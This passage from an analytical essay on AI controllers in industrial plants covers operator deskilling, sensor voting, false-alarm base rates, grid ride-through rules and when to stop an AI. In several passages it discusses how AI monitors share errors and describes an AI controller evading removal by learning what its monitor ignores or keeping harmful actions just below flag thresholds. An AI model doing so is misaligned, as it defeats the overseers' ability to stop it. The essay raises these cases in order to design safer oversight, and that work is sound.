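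The 15 minutes is only a guess based on how early people arrived for ordinary shifts. An operator doesn't always have to understand a problem before responding to it. Opening a cooling valve when an alarm sounds may take a minute, and Bainbridge suggests that operators practise such responses until they are automatic, so that they have time to diagnose the problem afterwards. This works if more cooling is safe whatever the fault is, but if it could make some faults worse, the operator has to identify the fault first.

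### Losing the skill

Bainbridge describes studies in which process operators moved a plant from one setting to another. Experienced operators took as few actions as possible, and the plant moved smoothly to the new setting. Inexperienced operators overshot, corrected and overshot again. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. The operator then has trouble telling whether a strange response from the plant comes from a fault or from a clumsy adjustment.

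Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of 1983, which were, in her words, "riding on their skills". People who joined later would never have had those skills.

The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards. The share in which the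 doctor found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. The fall also remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. That may also have changed the kind of patient they saw.

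Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. He suggested they may have behaved differently when the AI was off. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

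Two further results make me doubt that lost skill accounts for the whole fall. In the months after the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas or cancers in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with its help, also below the original 28.4%. Something that affected all the patients, such as a change in who was coming in, would explain the lower rates both with and without the AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after.

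A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates in the two countries aren't directly comparable.

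| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their first and last phases were nearly a year and a half apart on average, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

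Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so any loss of skill may be temporary. That would be reassuring for a hospital that is giving up AI for good, but less so in an emergency. An average over a hundred procedures might not reveal a poor first day, and a reactor's operator may have only the first 16 minutes to respond.

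Other evidence is mixed. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which detection without AI held steady, though doctors may have improved for other reasons over that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better colonoscopies later, but it covered only six doctors. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to letters about the Polish study, described it as hypothesis-generating and pointed to research on airline pilots whose manual skills had declined with heavy automation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the Polish finding as a signal that needs testing, which seems fair.

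van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, one of those letters, objects to the word "deskilling". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and may put the effort into something more useful, such as getting a better view of the bowel. This is a good defence of using AI, but it doesn't help with a takeover. An operator who has become excellent at planning production and forgotten how to adjust the valves still can't adjust the valves.

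Spotting polyps also differs from running a plant in how much of the task the AI does. The doctor holds the camera throughout, and the AI only advises. An operator whose AI moves the valves gives up much more of the task, so the loss of skill could be larger, but the colonoscopy studies can't show by how much.

### Having too few people

A plant may have one superb manual operator but need six. In the RAND commentary *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, Price (2026) gives the example of COBOL, an old programming language that many American government systems still use. Introductory courses rarely teach it, so fewer people now know it. When 24 million people lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep their unemployment benefit systems running.

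Price thinks AI could produce similar shortages even if it doesn't replace the workers. Students won't spend years training for a job they expect to disappear, and employers who expect automation soon may stop training people. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but hospitals still need them a decade later.

This is a judgement about the future, supported by one historical case. The same is true of Pendleton and colleagues' warning about displaced workers and CISA's warning about skill erosion. Both warnings are plausible, but neither document measures how many people a plant has lost or how much worse the remaining staff perform.

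A plant can estimate how many operators it would be short if its AI failed. At Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust the column's valves about every 15 minutes. If each adjustment took 3 minutes, one person doing nothing else could look after five such columns. A site with 20 columns under AI control would need four people if the AI failed everywhere at once, for example because of a faulty update. A shift of two could run ten columns and would have to shut down the other ten. On an ordinary day those two might have little to do, and a manager looking for savings would probably consider one of them unnecessary.

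### Keeping people able to take over

The most direct remedy is to let people regularly run the process themselves. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift. For medicine, van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. Separate records are useful in any case, because good combined results can hide a decline in what people can do alone.

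In the Polish study, doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, far more practice than any plant is likely to schedule, and their detection rate still fell. Either the fall had some other cause, or working without AI isn't enough to preserve the skill. One possible reason is that a doctor who misses a polyp usually doesn't find out. Bainbridge argues that people develop knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing whether the result was good. A practice shift should therefore end by comparing what the operator did with what would have worked better. The monthly shift without AI that would test a plant's equipment may not be enough to keep its staff skilled.

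Simulators let people practise emergencies that nobody would create on purpose. Bainbridge thinks a primitive simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that fast, accurate reactions require a realistic and expensive one. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

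Training people about AI is less certain to help. CISA recommends teaching staff the basics of AI so that they can judge its outputs, but in a trial Sánchez describes, physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. Staff probably also need independent evidence, such as the alternative sensors that CISA recommends. Bainbridge mentions a proposal to show the most important measurements on displays wired directly to the instruments, so that operators can still monitor the process when the computer fails. The case for this rests on simple engineering and doesn't depend on a trial.

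Operators can get an early warning by monitoring how much the AI is compensating for a problem. If the valve in the clogging pipe goes from 40% to 100% open over five hours, a temperature alarm sounds only when no more cooling is available. An alarm set to sound when the valve is 70% open gives the operator two and a half hours' warning. Bainbridge recommends monitoring for unusual movements of this kind. In Merat and colleagues' experiment, drivers watched the road more steadily when the handover came at a predictable time than when it was triggered by their looking away. They took about as long to regain steady steering in both cases, so a predictable handover may improve attention without restoring control any faster.

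Price proposes programmes to keep a reserve of people trained in essential work. The COBOL programmers were an accidental reserve, and they show that retired experts can be useful. But a reactor can't wait days for an expert the way a benefits system can. A plant needs a minimum number of qualified people on each shift, and it should base that number on how many units could lose their AI at the same time. Off-site experts could then relieve them during a long outage.

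### When no human is fast enough

Some processes move too quickly for people to take over. The reactor's worst case leaves only 20 seconds, and even a perfectly skilled operator would still be reading the alarm when that time ran out. Critics of manual fallbacks conclude that worrying about lost skill is pointless in such cases.

People can't take over quickly enough when a failure develops within seconds. Bainbridge says such failures require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the process if engineers can't provide one and the harm from a failure would be unacceptable. For these processes, the AI should be compared with an automatic fallback controller, because writing "revert to manual" in the safety plan doesn't provide a fallback.

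People still have work to do after those seconds. Once a simple controller is keeping the reactor cool, someone has to decide whether to save the batch or discard it, find out what went wrong, and judge when to restart. They may have minutes or hours to do this, but they have to understand the process. Where the response needs more steps than a person can carry out in time, Bainbridge would automate some of them and leave the rest to a highly practised operator. So speed changes which skills are worth preserving. Operators of a plant with a good automatic fallback still need to know how the reaction behaves, even if they forget how to make fine adjustments to a valve.

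### Timing a real takeover

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without AI in random order. Such a trial would need about 825 colonoscopies in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and more to allow for differences between doctors. It should report the first day without AI separately from the following months. It also needs many more than 19 doctors, because otherwise a few doctors performing poorly for a few months could produce the result.

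Researchers could recruit plant crews whose AI has been running for different lengths of time and have them take over a simulated process without warning. They would record how long each crew took to make its first correct adjustment, how long the process took to settle, and whether it passed a safety limit. Assigning some crews at random to a monthly manual shift, some to simulator practice and some to neither would show which remedy works. Repeating the test with half the usual staff would show how many people a takeover needs.

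The results would replace the guessed handover failure rate in the stop threshold. In the earlier example, a successful handover meant a loss of 0.5, a failed one added another 20, and the possible harm was 100. If 3 crews out of 20 lost control, the expected loss from stopping would be 0.5 + 0.15 × 20 = 3.5, and the threshold would be 3.5%. With so few crews, the true failure rate could be from about 3% to 38%, which puts the threshold between roughly 1% and 8%. Plants would have to pool their results to narrow this range.

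## Needless stops against missed faults

A fallback or a practised crew helps only once something has triggered the AI's removal. A more sensitive monitor misses fewer real faults but removes the AI more often when nothing is wrong. The four views differ on how sensitive it should be. People who want a stop control that always works tend to accept needless stops in order to catch every fault. People who prefer to watch don't want the monitor to stop anything by itself. Supporters of fallbacks worry less about needless stops, because with a good fallback they do little harm. People who expect shutdown promises to fail suspect that staff will disable a monitor that keeps interrupting them.

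Engineers at process plants and power grids have dealt with this trade-off for decades. Plant engineers have worked out how to calculate it, and grid engineers have learned that needless stops can cause the disaster they are meant to prevent.

### How a plant's sensors vote

Engineers call a plant's automatic shutdown layer a safety instrumented system. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a storage tank in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*. The tank may overflow if the valve that controls filling opens by mistake, so engineers can add a separate safety system to prevent an overflow.

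A sensor in such a system can fail in two ways. It can stick at a normal reading, and then nobody knows it is broken until the next test or emergency. Or it can report a danger that isn't there, which causes a spurious trip. Adding sensors helps with one kind of failure or the other, depending on how many have to agree before the plant stops.

Let λ be the rate at which one sensor fails in the hidden, dangerous way, and *T* the time between tests. Each interval has λ*T* such failures, and each lasts half the interval on average before a test finds it. The sensor is therefore broken for a fraction λ*T*/2 of the time, which is also the chance that it fails when the plant needs it.

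With two sensors, either of which can trip the plant, protection fails only if both are broken. At a time *t* after the last test, the chance of that is about (λ*t*)², which averages (λ*T*)²/3 over the test interval *T*. With three sensors, two of which must agree to trip the plant, protection fails if any two are broken. There are three possible pairs, so the average chance is about three times as high, or (λ*T*)².

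If each sensor raises a false alarm *s* times a year, a plant that either of two sensors can trip will have 2*s* spurious trips a year. Under two-of-three voting, a spurious trip requires two sensors to be in false alarm at the same time. A first false alarm occurs 3*s* times a year, and it leads to a trip only if one of the other two sensors, with a combined rate of 2*s*, also raises one before staff repair the first. If a repair takes *r* years, the rate of spurious trips is 6*s*²*r* a year.

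Suppose λ is 0.02 a year, *T* is one year, *s* is 0.1 a year and a repair takes 24 hours.

| What it takes to trip the plant | Chance of failing when needed | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λ*T*/2 = 1% | *s*: one every 10 years |
| Either of two | (λ*T*)²/3 = 0.013% | 2*s*: one every 5 years |
| Both of two | λ*T* = 2% | 2*s*²*r*: one every 18,000 years |
| Any two of three | (λ*T*)² = 0.04% | 6*s*²*r*: one every 6,000 years |

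Two-of-three voting is slightly worse than either-of-two at catching real hazards, but far better at avoiding needless stops. Suppose a real hazard arises once in ten years and does 100 units of harm if the protection fails, while each needless stop does 20 units. The expected harm each year is then 2.1 units with one sensor, 4.0 with either-of-two, 0.2 with both-of-two and less than 0.01 with two-of-three. Either-of-two would be the best choice only if a needless stop did less than about 0.013 units of harm.

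PTQ's *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024), from a trade magazine for oil refiners, gives the same failure probabilities but warns engineers not to use such simple equations for real designs. The full equations, in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), also count the failures that a system detects by itself and the time it takes to repair them. None of these equations covers the shutdown valve, which can stick and prevent a shutdown even when all three thermometers work perfectly.

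The 6,000-year figure also depends on someone repairing the first faulty sensor within a day. PTQ uses a formula that in effect leaves a false reading in place for half the test interval on average. With the numbers above, this gives a spurious trip about every 42 years. That is still better than one sensor alone, but voting loses most of its benefit when nobody acts on the first false vote.

### Failures that reach every sensor

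The arithmetic so far assumes that sensors fail independently. In a real plant, one technician may calibrate all three thermometers wrongly, or one blocked pipe may cut off all three pressure gauges. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, allows for it by adding the term β × λ*T*/2, where β is the fraction of a sensor's dangerous hidden failures that have a common cause.

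If β is 10%, this term is 0.1%. The chance of failing when needed rises from 0.04% to 0.14% for two-of-three voting, and from 0.013% to about 0.11% for either-of-two. The two figures, which differed by a factor of three, are now nearly the same. Because of common causes, adding more sensors of the same kind can't bring the chance of failure below 0.1%.

Failures that affect every sensor at once limit the gain on needless stops even more. If one false alarm in ten is of this kind, the plant gets a spurious trip about every 98 years instead of every 6,000, and the expected yearly loss in the example rises from less than 0.01 to about 0.22. Voting still cuts the loss to about a tenth of the loss with one sensor, which is well worth three thermometers. If all failures were independent, it would cut the loss to less than a hundredth.

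The formulas are harder to apply to AI monitors. Suppose three AI models watch a controller's commands, each model misses 10% of the dangerous ones, and two votes are enough to stop the controller. If their misses are independent, the panel misses 2.8%. If half of each model's misses are cases that fool all three, the panel misses 5.8%. Three copies of one model with the same instructions would miss nearly 10% and cost three times as much to run as one.

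Research on language models suggests that a large overlap is realistic. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four possible answers, models picking wrong answers at random would agree about a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

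*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend, with mistakes becoming more alike as models become more capable. It also finds that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. That is worrying for a plant that uses one model to control a process and a similar model to check it.

Neither study tested monitors in a plant, and both used models that are now well over a year old. The 60% figure can't serve as β because it covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often one model's error comes with another's. Still, the trend is toward less independent votes as models improve.

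A failed thermometer can be replaced after the yearly test, which is why *T* appears in the formulas. An AI monitor, by contrast, will probably miss a certain kind of dangerous command every time if it misses it once, and testing will reveal the gap only if the testers think to include that kind of command. An attacker, or a controller that learns what the monitor ignores, can also exploit the gap repeatedly. A trick that fools a model reading the commands is unlikely to alter the flow of cooling water, so a better panel would combine that model with other kinds of evidence, such as a fixed list of permitted temperatures and a heat balance calculated from separate instruments.

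### When most alarms are false

Even a monitor with no common-cause problem can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an AI controller has one real fault in 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of continuous running. The monitor catches that fault but also has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each hour. Over that period it will raise about ten false alarms and one true one, so an alarm has only a 9% chance of being real.

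That evidence is too weak to justify a stop under the earlier threshold of 20%. If each stop caused a loss of 20, a plant that stopped at every alarm would lose 220 over the period to prevent a harm of 100. It would do better with no monitor. Yet the monitor is right in 99.9% of ordinary hours, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure.

CISA and its partners ask plant owners to know how an AI system's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones. This is one of the most useful items in their guidance because a sales brochure's accuracy figures don't include the base rate. The owner has to supply it, and for rare faults it may be little more than a guess. If real faults came once in 100,000 hours, the same monitor would raise about a hundred false alarms for each true one.

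The obvious response is to make the monitor less sensitive. The table shows three settings for an imaginary monitor over 10,000 hours, assuming that the plant stops at every alarm and that a stop prevents all the harm from a real fault.

| False-alarm rate per hour | Share of real faults caught | Net gain if a stop costs 20 | Net gain if a stop costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | −120 | 89 |
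| 0.01% | 70% | 36 | 68 |
| 0.001% | 40% | 30 | 40 |

When stopping costs 20, the middle setting is best, even though the monitor misses three faults in ten. When it costs 1, the plant should choose the most sensitive setting and accept ten needless stops. People who favor frequent stops and people who favor rare ones may therefore disagree only about *C*, the cost of stopping.

A plant can also keep the sensitive setting and check each alarm before it acts. Suppose an independent check confirms 90% of real faults and 5% of false alarms. It then confirms an average of 0.5 of the ten false alarms, and a confirmed alarm has a 64% chance of being real, far above the threshold. But if half of the monitor's false alarms come from something that also fools the check, it confirms more than five of them, and a confirmed alarm has only about a 15% chance of being real. The plant then shouldn't stop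 even for a confirmed alarm, so correlated errors make the check useless, as they do the vote.

A check also takes time, which a fast reaction may not allow. One way around this is to vary the response with the alarm. Course notes from NTNU, a Norwegian university, distinguish between false activation of a single component, of a safety function, and of a shutdown of the whole process. An unconfirmed alarm could limit how far the AI can move the valves, a confirmed one could hand control to the fallback, and only a dangerous temperature would stop the reaction.

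### How nuisance trips become missing protection

A needless stop loses production, and people can make mistakes when they reset and restart the plant. CISA warns that false alarms from AI could cause safety incidents as well as downtime, because they distract operators and add to their mental load. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, the main standards for safety instrumented systems, contain no formula for the rate of needless stops, or "spurious trips". A designer can therefore meet the standards' limits on missed hazards and still deliver a system that stops too often for staff to tolerate.

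Staff tend to switch off a safety system that often gives false alarms. The drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* is a well-documented case. On 20 April 2010 gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the rig and exploded, killing eleven people. The rig had a general alarm that could sound automatically when detectors found fire or gas. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told federal investigators that July that managers had kept the alarm from sounding automatically for about a year because they didn't want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning.

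Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that it had deliberately set up the alarm this way so that a person would decide when to sound it and a minor problem in one place wouldn't set it off everywhere. Both accounts describe the same decision to rely on a person, because someone judged that an automatic alarm would go off too often when it wasn't needed. That night, the person responsible had many detectors going off at once. Nobody can say how many of the eleven people who died would have lived if the alarm had sounded automatically.

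Even occasional bypassing causes more missed faults than all the sensor failures in the earlier example. There, two-of-three voting failed 0.14% of the time it was needed, including common-cause failures. If staff bypass it for 5% of the year, about 18 days, it fails 5.1% of the time, which is worse than a single thermometer. The real figure may be higher, because staff are most likely to bypass a trip when the process is behaving strangely.

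People who mainly fear missed faults also have reason to care about spurious trips, because a monitor that stops an AI controller every six weeks on a false alarm may not stay connected for long. The plant can limit the damage by making every bypass of the monitor expire at the end of the shift, recording who asked for it, and treating a third bypass in a month as a fault in the monitor that engineers have to fix. None of these measures will last if the monitor keeps raising false alarms.

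### Equipment that left the grid to protect itself

A needless stop at one plant mostly harms that plant, but on a power grid the disruption can spread. If many generators disconnect at once, supply falls short of demand and the grid's frequency drops. If many users disconnect at once, frequency rises, and voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. Any of these changes can make more equipment disconnect to protect itself.

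The Blue Cut fire in southern California alerted American grid engineers to this problem. On 16 August 2016 the fire caused 13 faults on 500-kilovolt lines and two on 287-kilovolt lines. Protective equipment cleared one of these faults normally, but solar plants over a wide area still cut their output by about 1,200 megawatts, according to ESIG's *Recent Bulk Power System Disturbances Involving Solar PV*.

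The fault was in how the solar plants' inverters, which turn a panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current, responded to the disturbance; the fire hadn't damaged the plants. Some inverters reacted to an incorrect, near-instantaneous reading of the grid's frequency. ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW* explains that operators had configured others to stop supplying current whenever voltage went outside 90–110% of normal. For its *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018), NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, collected data from 26 solar developments with inverters from 10 manufacturers. The variety of suppliers gave little protection because so many of their products responded to the same event in the same way.

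Data centres showed the same pattern on the demand side. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. The line's automatic controls tried to restore it three times from each end, which produced six short faults in 82 seconds. Each fault cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal for at most 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand then left the grid, though the utility's own equipment had disconnected none of it (NERC's *Incident Review*).

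NERC traced most of the loss to a counting rule. Many data centres have backup systems that switch to their own power after three voltage disturbances within a minute and stay there until somebody switches them back by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this "3 strikes you're out". The third disturbance came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand then left the grid and didn't return for hours. The repeated attempts to restore the line were sensible, and so was the rule that moved computers off an unreliable supply, but nobody had checked how the two would interact.

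The grid coped, and frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60. Operators disconnected equipment that was holding voltage up. But NERC pointed out that engineers had long planned for the sudden loss of large generators but not for losing so many users at once. The people running the data centres had little reason to notice the harm to the grid. POWER Magazine observes that it doesn't appear as a problem in a data centre's own event log, where a switch to backup power looks like a success.

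A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service. According to PJM, which runs the grid there and in parts of a dozen other states, data centres using 2,970 megawatts disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which caused a further 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's system fell by about 3,800 megawatts, its largest such loss ever. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and there was no blackout. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the data centres, "We feel they are disconnecting too early."

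On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, in a cascade that took about 90 seconds. Restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal (Digital Substation). The blackout was the most severe in Europe for more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026).

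The official inquiry, which the European association of grid operators published in March 2026, found no single cause. ENTSO-E (2026) lists oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differences in how operators regulated voltage, and generators that cut their output or disconnected. Together these made voltage rise quickly, and more generators disconnected, leading to the cascade. Manufacturers' data showed that many small solar inverters tripped on high voltage, and the report notes that these can be sensitive even when voltage on the main network is within limits (World Game Workshop, *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*). The remedies include stricter adherence to the settings at which equipment may disconnect (T&D World, *The Iberian Outage*).

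The Iberian blackout happened partly because voltage was allowed to get dangerously high, not only because equipment disconnected too readily. A generator that stays connected at such a voltage can be destroyed, and then it can't help restore the grid. In the Californian, Virginian and Iberian events, each disconnection was reasonable given the conditions at that machine, but it made conditions worse for the machines that stayed connected.

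### What ride-through rules require

Grid engineers responded by limiting when owners may disconnect their equipment. A ride-through rule lists the disturbances during which equipment must stay connected, and for how long. The owner may disconnect it outside those limits.

NERC has two such standards for generators. PRC-024 governs protection settings, and sets a range of voltages and frequencies in which a generator's protection must not trip it. A generator can meet this standard and still drop out because of some other control, as the solar inverters showed. PRC-029, which covers solar, wind and battery plants, therefore requires the plant to keep running through the disturbance. By August 2026, the first version of PRC-029 had been approved and a revision had passed its final ballot, according to *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026).

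The revision adds a narrow exemption for plants, typically offshore wind farms, that connect through a direct-current cable and burn off surplus energy as heat when the grid can't take it. Their equipment can absorb only a limited, measurable amount of heat before it fails, so the revision excuses them from riding through repeated disturbances within a ten-second window, provided that the hardware meets a minimum standard (Mali and Davis (2026), in *Reliability Compliance Update*).

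No such rule applied to data centres until recently, because standards written for generators didn't cover users of electricity. Texas acted first among the American grids described here. *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026), from ERCOT, the company that runs most of the state's grid, explains that these facilities were tripping during small, routine disturbances. ERCOT's rule took effect on 1 August 2026, and the full text is in its *PUCT Report* (2026).

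Under the rule, a large data centre must stay connected indefinitely while voltage is between 90% and 110% of normal, for at least 2 seconds if it falls to between 80% and 90%, for half a second between 50% and 80%, and for 0.15 seconds below 35%. Once voltage recovers, the data centre must generally draw at least 90% of its earlier power from the grid within two seconds. If voltage exceeds 120% of normal, the rule allows the data centre to disconnect immediately but does not require it to.

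Other clauses address the mistakes of 2016 and 2024. Protection may not disconnect a data centre because of an instantaneous frequency reading. It also may not disconnect one just because it has counted a certain number of disturbances, if the data centre was required to ride through each of them. If the hardware makes a counting rule unavoidable, the data centre must stay connected through at least six disturbances in 90 seconds. These terms would have required the Virginian data centres to stay connected in July 2024, because they met six disturbances in 82 seconds, each far shorter than 0.15 seconds.

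A data centre that fails to ride through a grid disturbance has 90 days to find the cause, 90 more to write a plan and normally 180 to carry it out. If the data centre poses an imminent risk to the grid, ERCOT can disconnect it until it proves it can comply. The rule limits when the data centre's equipment can disconnect automatically, while giving ERCOT more power to disconnect the data centre itself.

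Industry groups objected that suitable technology might not be available and that ERCOT had no authority over its customers' equipment. They won some changes, and data centres already running on 14 November 2025 are exempt unless they make a large enough modification. The exemption weakens the rule for the data centres where the problem began.

National rules are slower. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest Virginian event, the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to file its first standards for data centres by the end of the year, saying that voluntary timelines were no longer enough (FERC, 2026, *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)*). The proposed standards passed their final ballot in October and would cover sites of 50 megawatts or more on lines of at least 100 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for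 AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM both sent proposals to the regulator in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). But NERC's first phase doesn't include ride-through, which PJM expects in 2027.

PJM didn't wait to make its own proposal, which would require ride-through from 16 January 2027 for new sites of at least 50 megawatts and give existing ones a year to comply. PJM (2026) says the proposal would have reduced the effects of the July event. An earlier draft would have let PJM require a site contributing to a cascade to comply within 90 days (PJM (2026)).

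These rules for data centres came ten years after the Blue Cut fire. Engineers had understood the mechanism since 2016, but they had written the remedy for only one kind of equipment, so the same problem recurred in the next kind.

### A ride-through rule for an AI controller

An AI controller in a plant also faces routine disturbances, such as a sensor dropping out, a network link failing for a few seconds, or a monitor flagging a command that turns out to be harmless. A ride-through rule would specify in advance which of these the AI must keep operating through, and for how long. A rule for the reactor, where the fallback had to take over by 156°C, might look like this.

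| Disturbance | Required response |
|---|---|
| One of three thermometers disagrees with the others | The AI keeps control, and staff repair the thermometer within 24 hours |
| The link to the monitor fails | The AI keeps control for up to 10 minutes, then hands over |
| The monitor flags a command, but an independent check doesn't | The AI keeps control for up to 5 minutes, with small valve movements only, while an operator looks |
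| The monitor and the check flag the same command | The AI hands over at once |
| The temperature reaches 156°C | The AI hands over at once |
| An authorised person orders a stop | The AI hands over at once |

The last rows are stricter than the grid rules, which specify when equipment may disconnect but seldom when it must. An AI rule needs to specify both, because a developer told only to avoid needless stops would have an excuse to avoid necessary ones. The final row also keeps the rule compatible with a stop control that always works, because ride-through would apply only to automatic triggers, not to the person with the authority to stop the system.

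The grid's experience suggests that neither a single instantaneous reading nor a count of minor events that should each be tolerated should remove the AI, unless the count itself is evidence of something worse. It also suggests that inspectors should look at what happened in real disturbances as well as at the settings, and that every needless handover or missed fault should be reported within a fixed time. After a few years, plants could use measured false-alarm rates in the base-rate calculation instead of guesses.

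The rule should also account for many sites acting at once. Suppose 200 plants use the same model and the same monitor, and a faulty update makes every monitor raise an alarm in the same minute. Even if every plant hands over control safely, their customers and the grid that supplies them could face serious problems if 30 of the plants have to cut production to do so. A developer could test for this by sending the same disturbance to copies of all 200 configurations and counting how many would hand over control.

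### Faults that no instrument can measure

A grid engineer can specify "50% of normal voltage for half a second" because two engineers with good meters will agree on the voltage. Many AI faults can't be measured this way. If a controller has learned to favour output over safety in conditions nobody has tested, no reading shows how far it has departed from normal. A monitor may give a suspicion score of 0.07, but the score means little unless someone has checked that about 7% of cases with that score are real faults, and for rare faults there won't be enough cases to check.

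Measurement wasn't perfect on the grid either, since some of the inverters in 2016 acted on false frequency readings. But engineers could later compare those readings with the true frequency and write a rule against the error. After an AI incident, people may still disagree about whether the AI was at fault.

Waiting is also safer on a grid than with an AI. Grid equipment can ride through a short voltage drop because other equipment is already clearing the fault, usually within a fraction of a second. When an AI begins to behave strangely, nothing else is correcting the problem. A five-minute wait gives an operator time to look, but a real fault can do damage in that time, so the table allows only small valve movements during the wait.

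Unlike a voltage drop, an AI trying to avoid removal could learn the rules and exploit them. It could use the five more minutes that a single flag allows, or keep each harmful action just below the level that triggers a flag. Keeping the limits secret would help a little, but operators have to know them and the AI may be reading the operators' documents. It is more reliable to base the limits on what the AI can do to the process in the time allowed, so that it gains little by using all of that time.

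These differences suggest using ride-through only for disturbances that instruments can measure, such as lost signals, late commands and sensors that disagree. Such disturbances probably cause many needless stops, and a rule for them would be about as easy to check as the one in Texas. For suspected misbehaviour, operators have to use judgement and weigh the cost of being wrong. In the earlier example, the monitor that raised ten false alarms for each true one was the worst choice when a stop cost 20 and the best when it cost 1. Operators can therefore benefit from measuring and reducing the cost of a handover, even if they can't measure the AI's faults.

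## Whether costly stops are carried out

The last question dividing the four views is whether people who can stop a system will do so when stopping it does harm. People who want a stop control that always works assume someone will use it. People who expect shutdown promises to fail think whoever is in charge will usually find a reason to wait. Fallbacks and passive monitoring also depend on this, since someone often has to act on a warning.

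Letting a system keep running is sometimes the right decision, because the risk may be below the stop threshold. Very little of the evidence can show that people avoid stops they ought to make, because that requires cases in which the risk was above the threshold and the person deciding had reason to know it.

### What stopped 1,213 harmful AI systems

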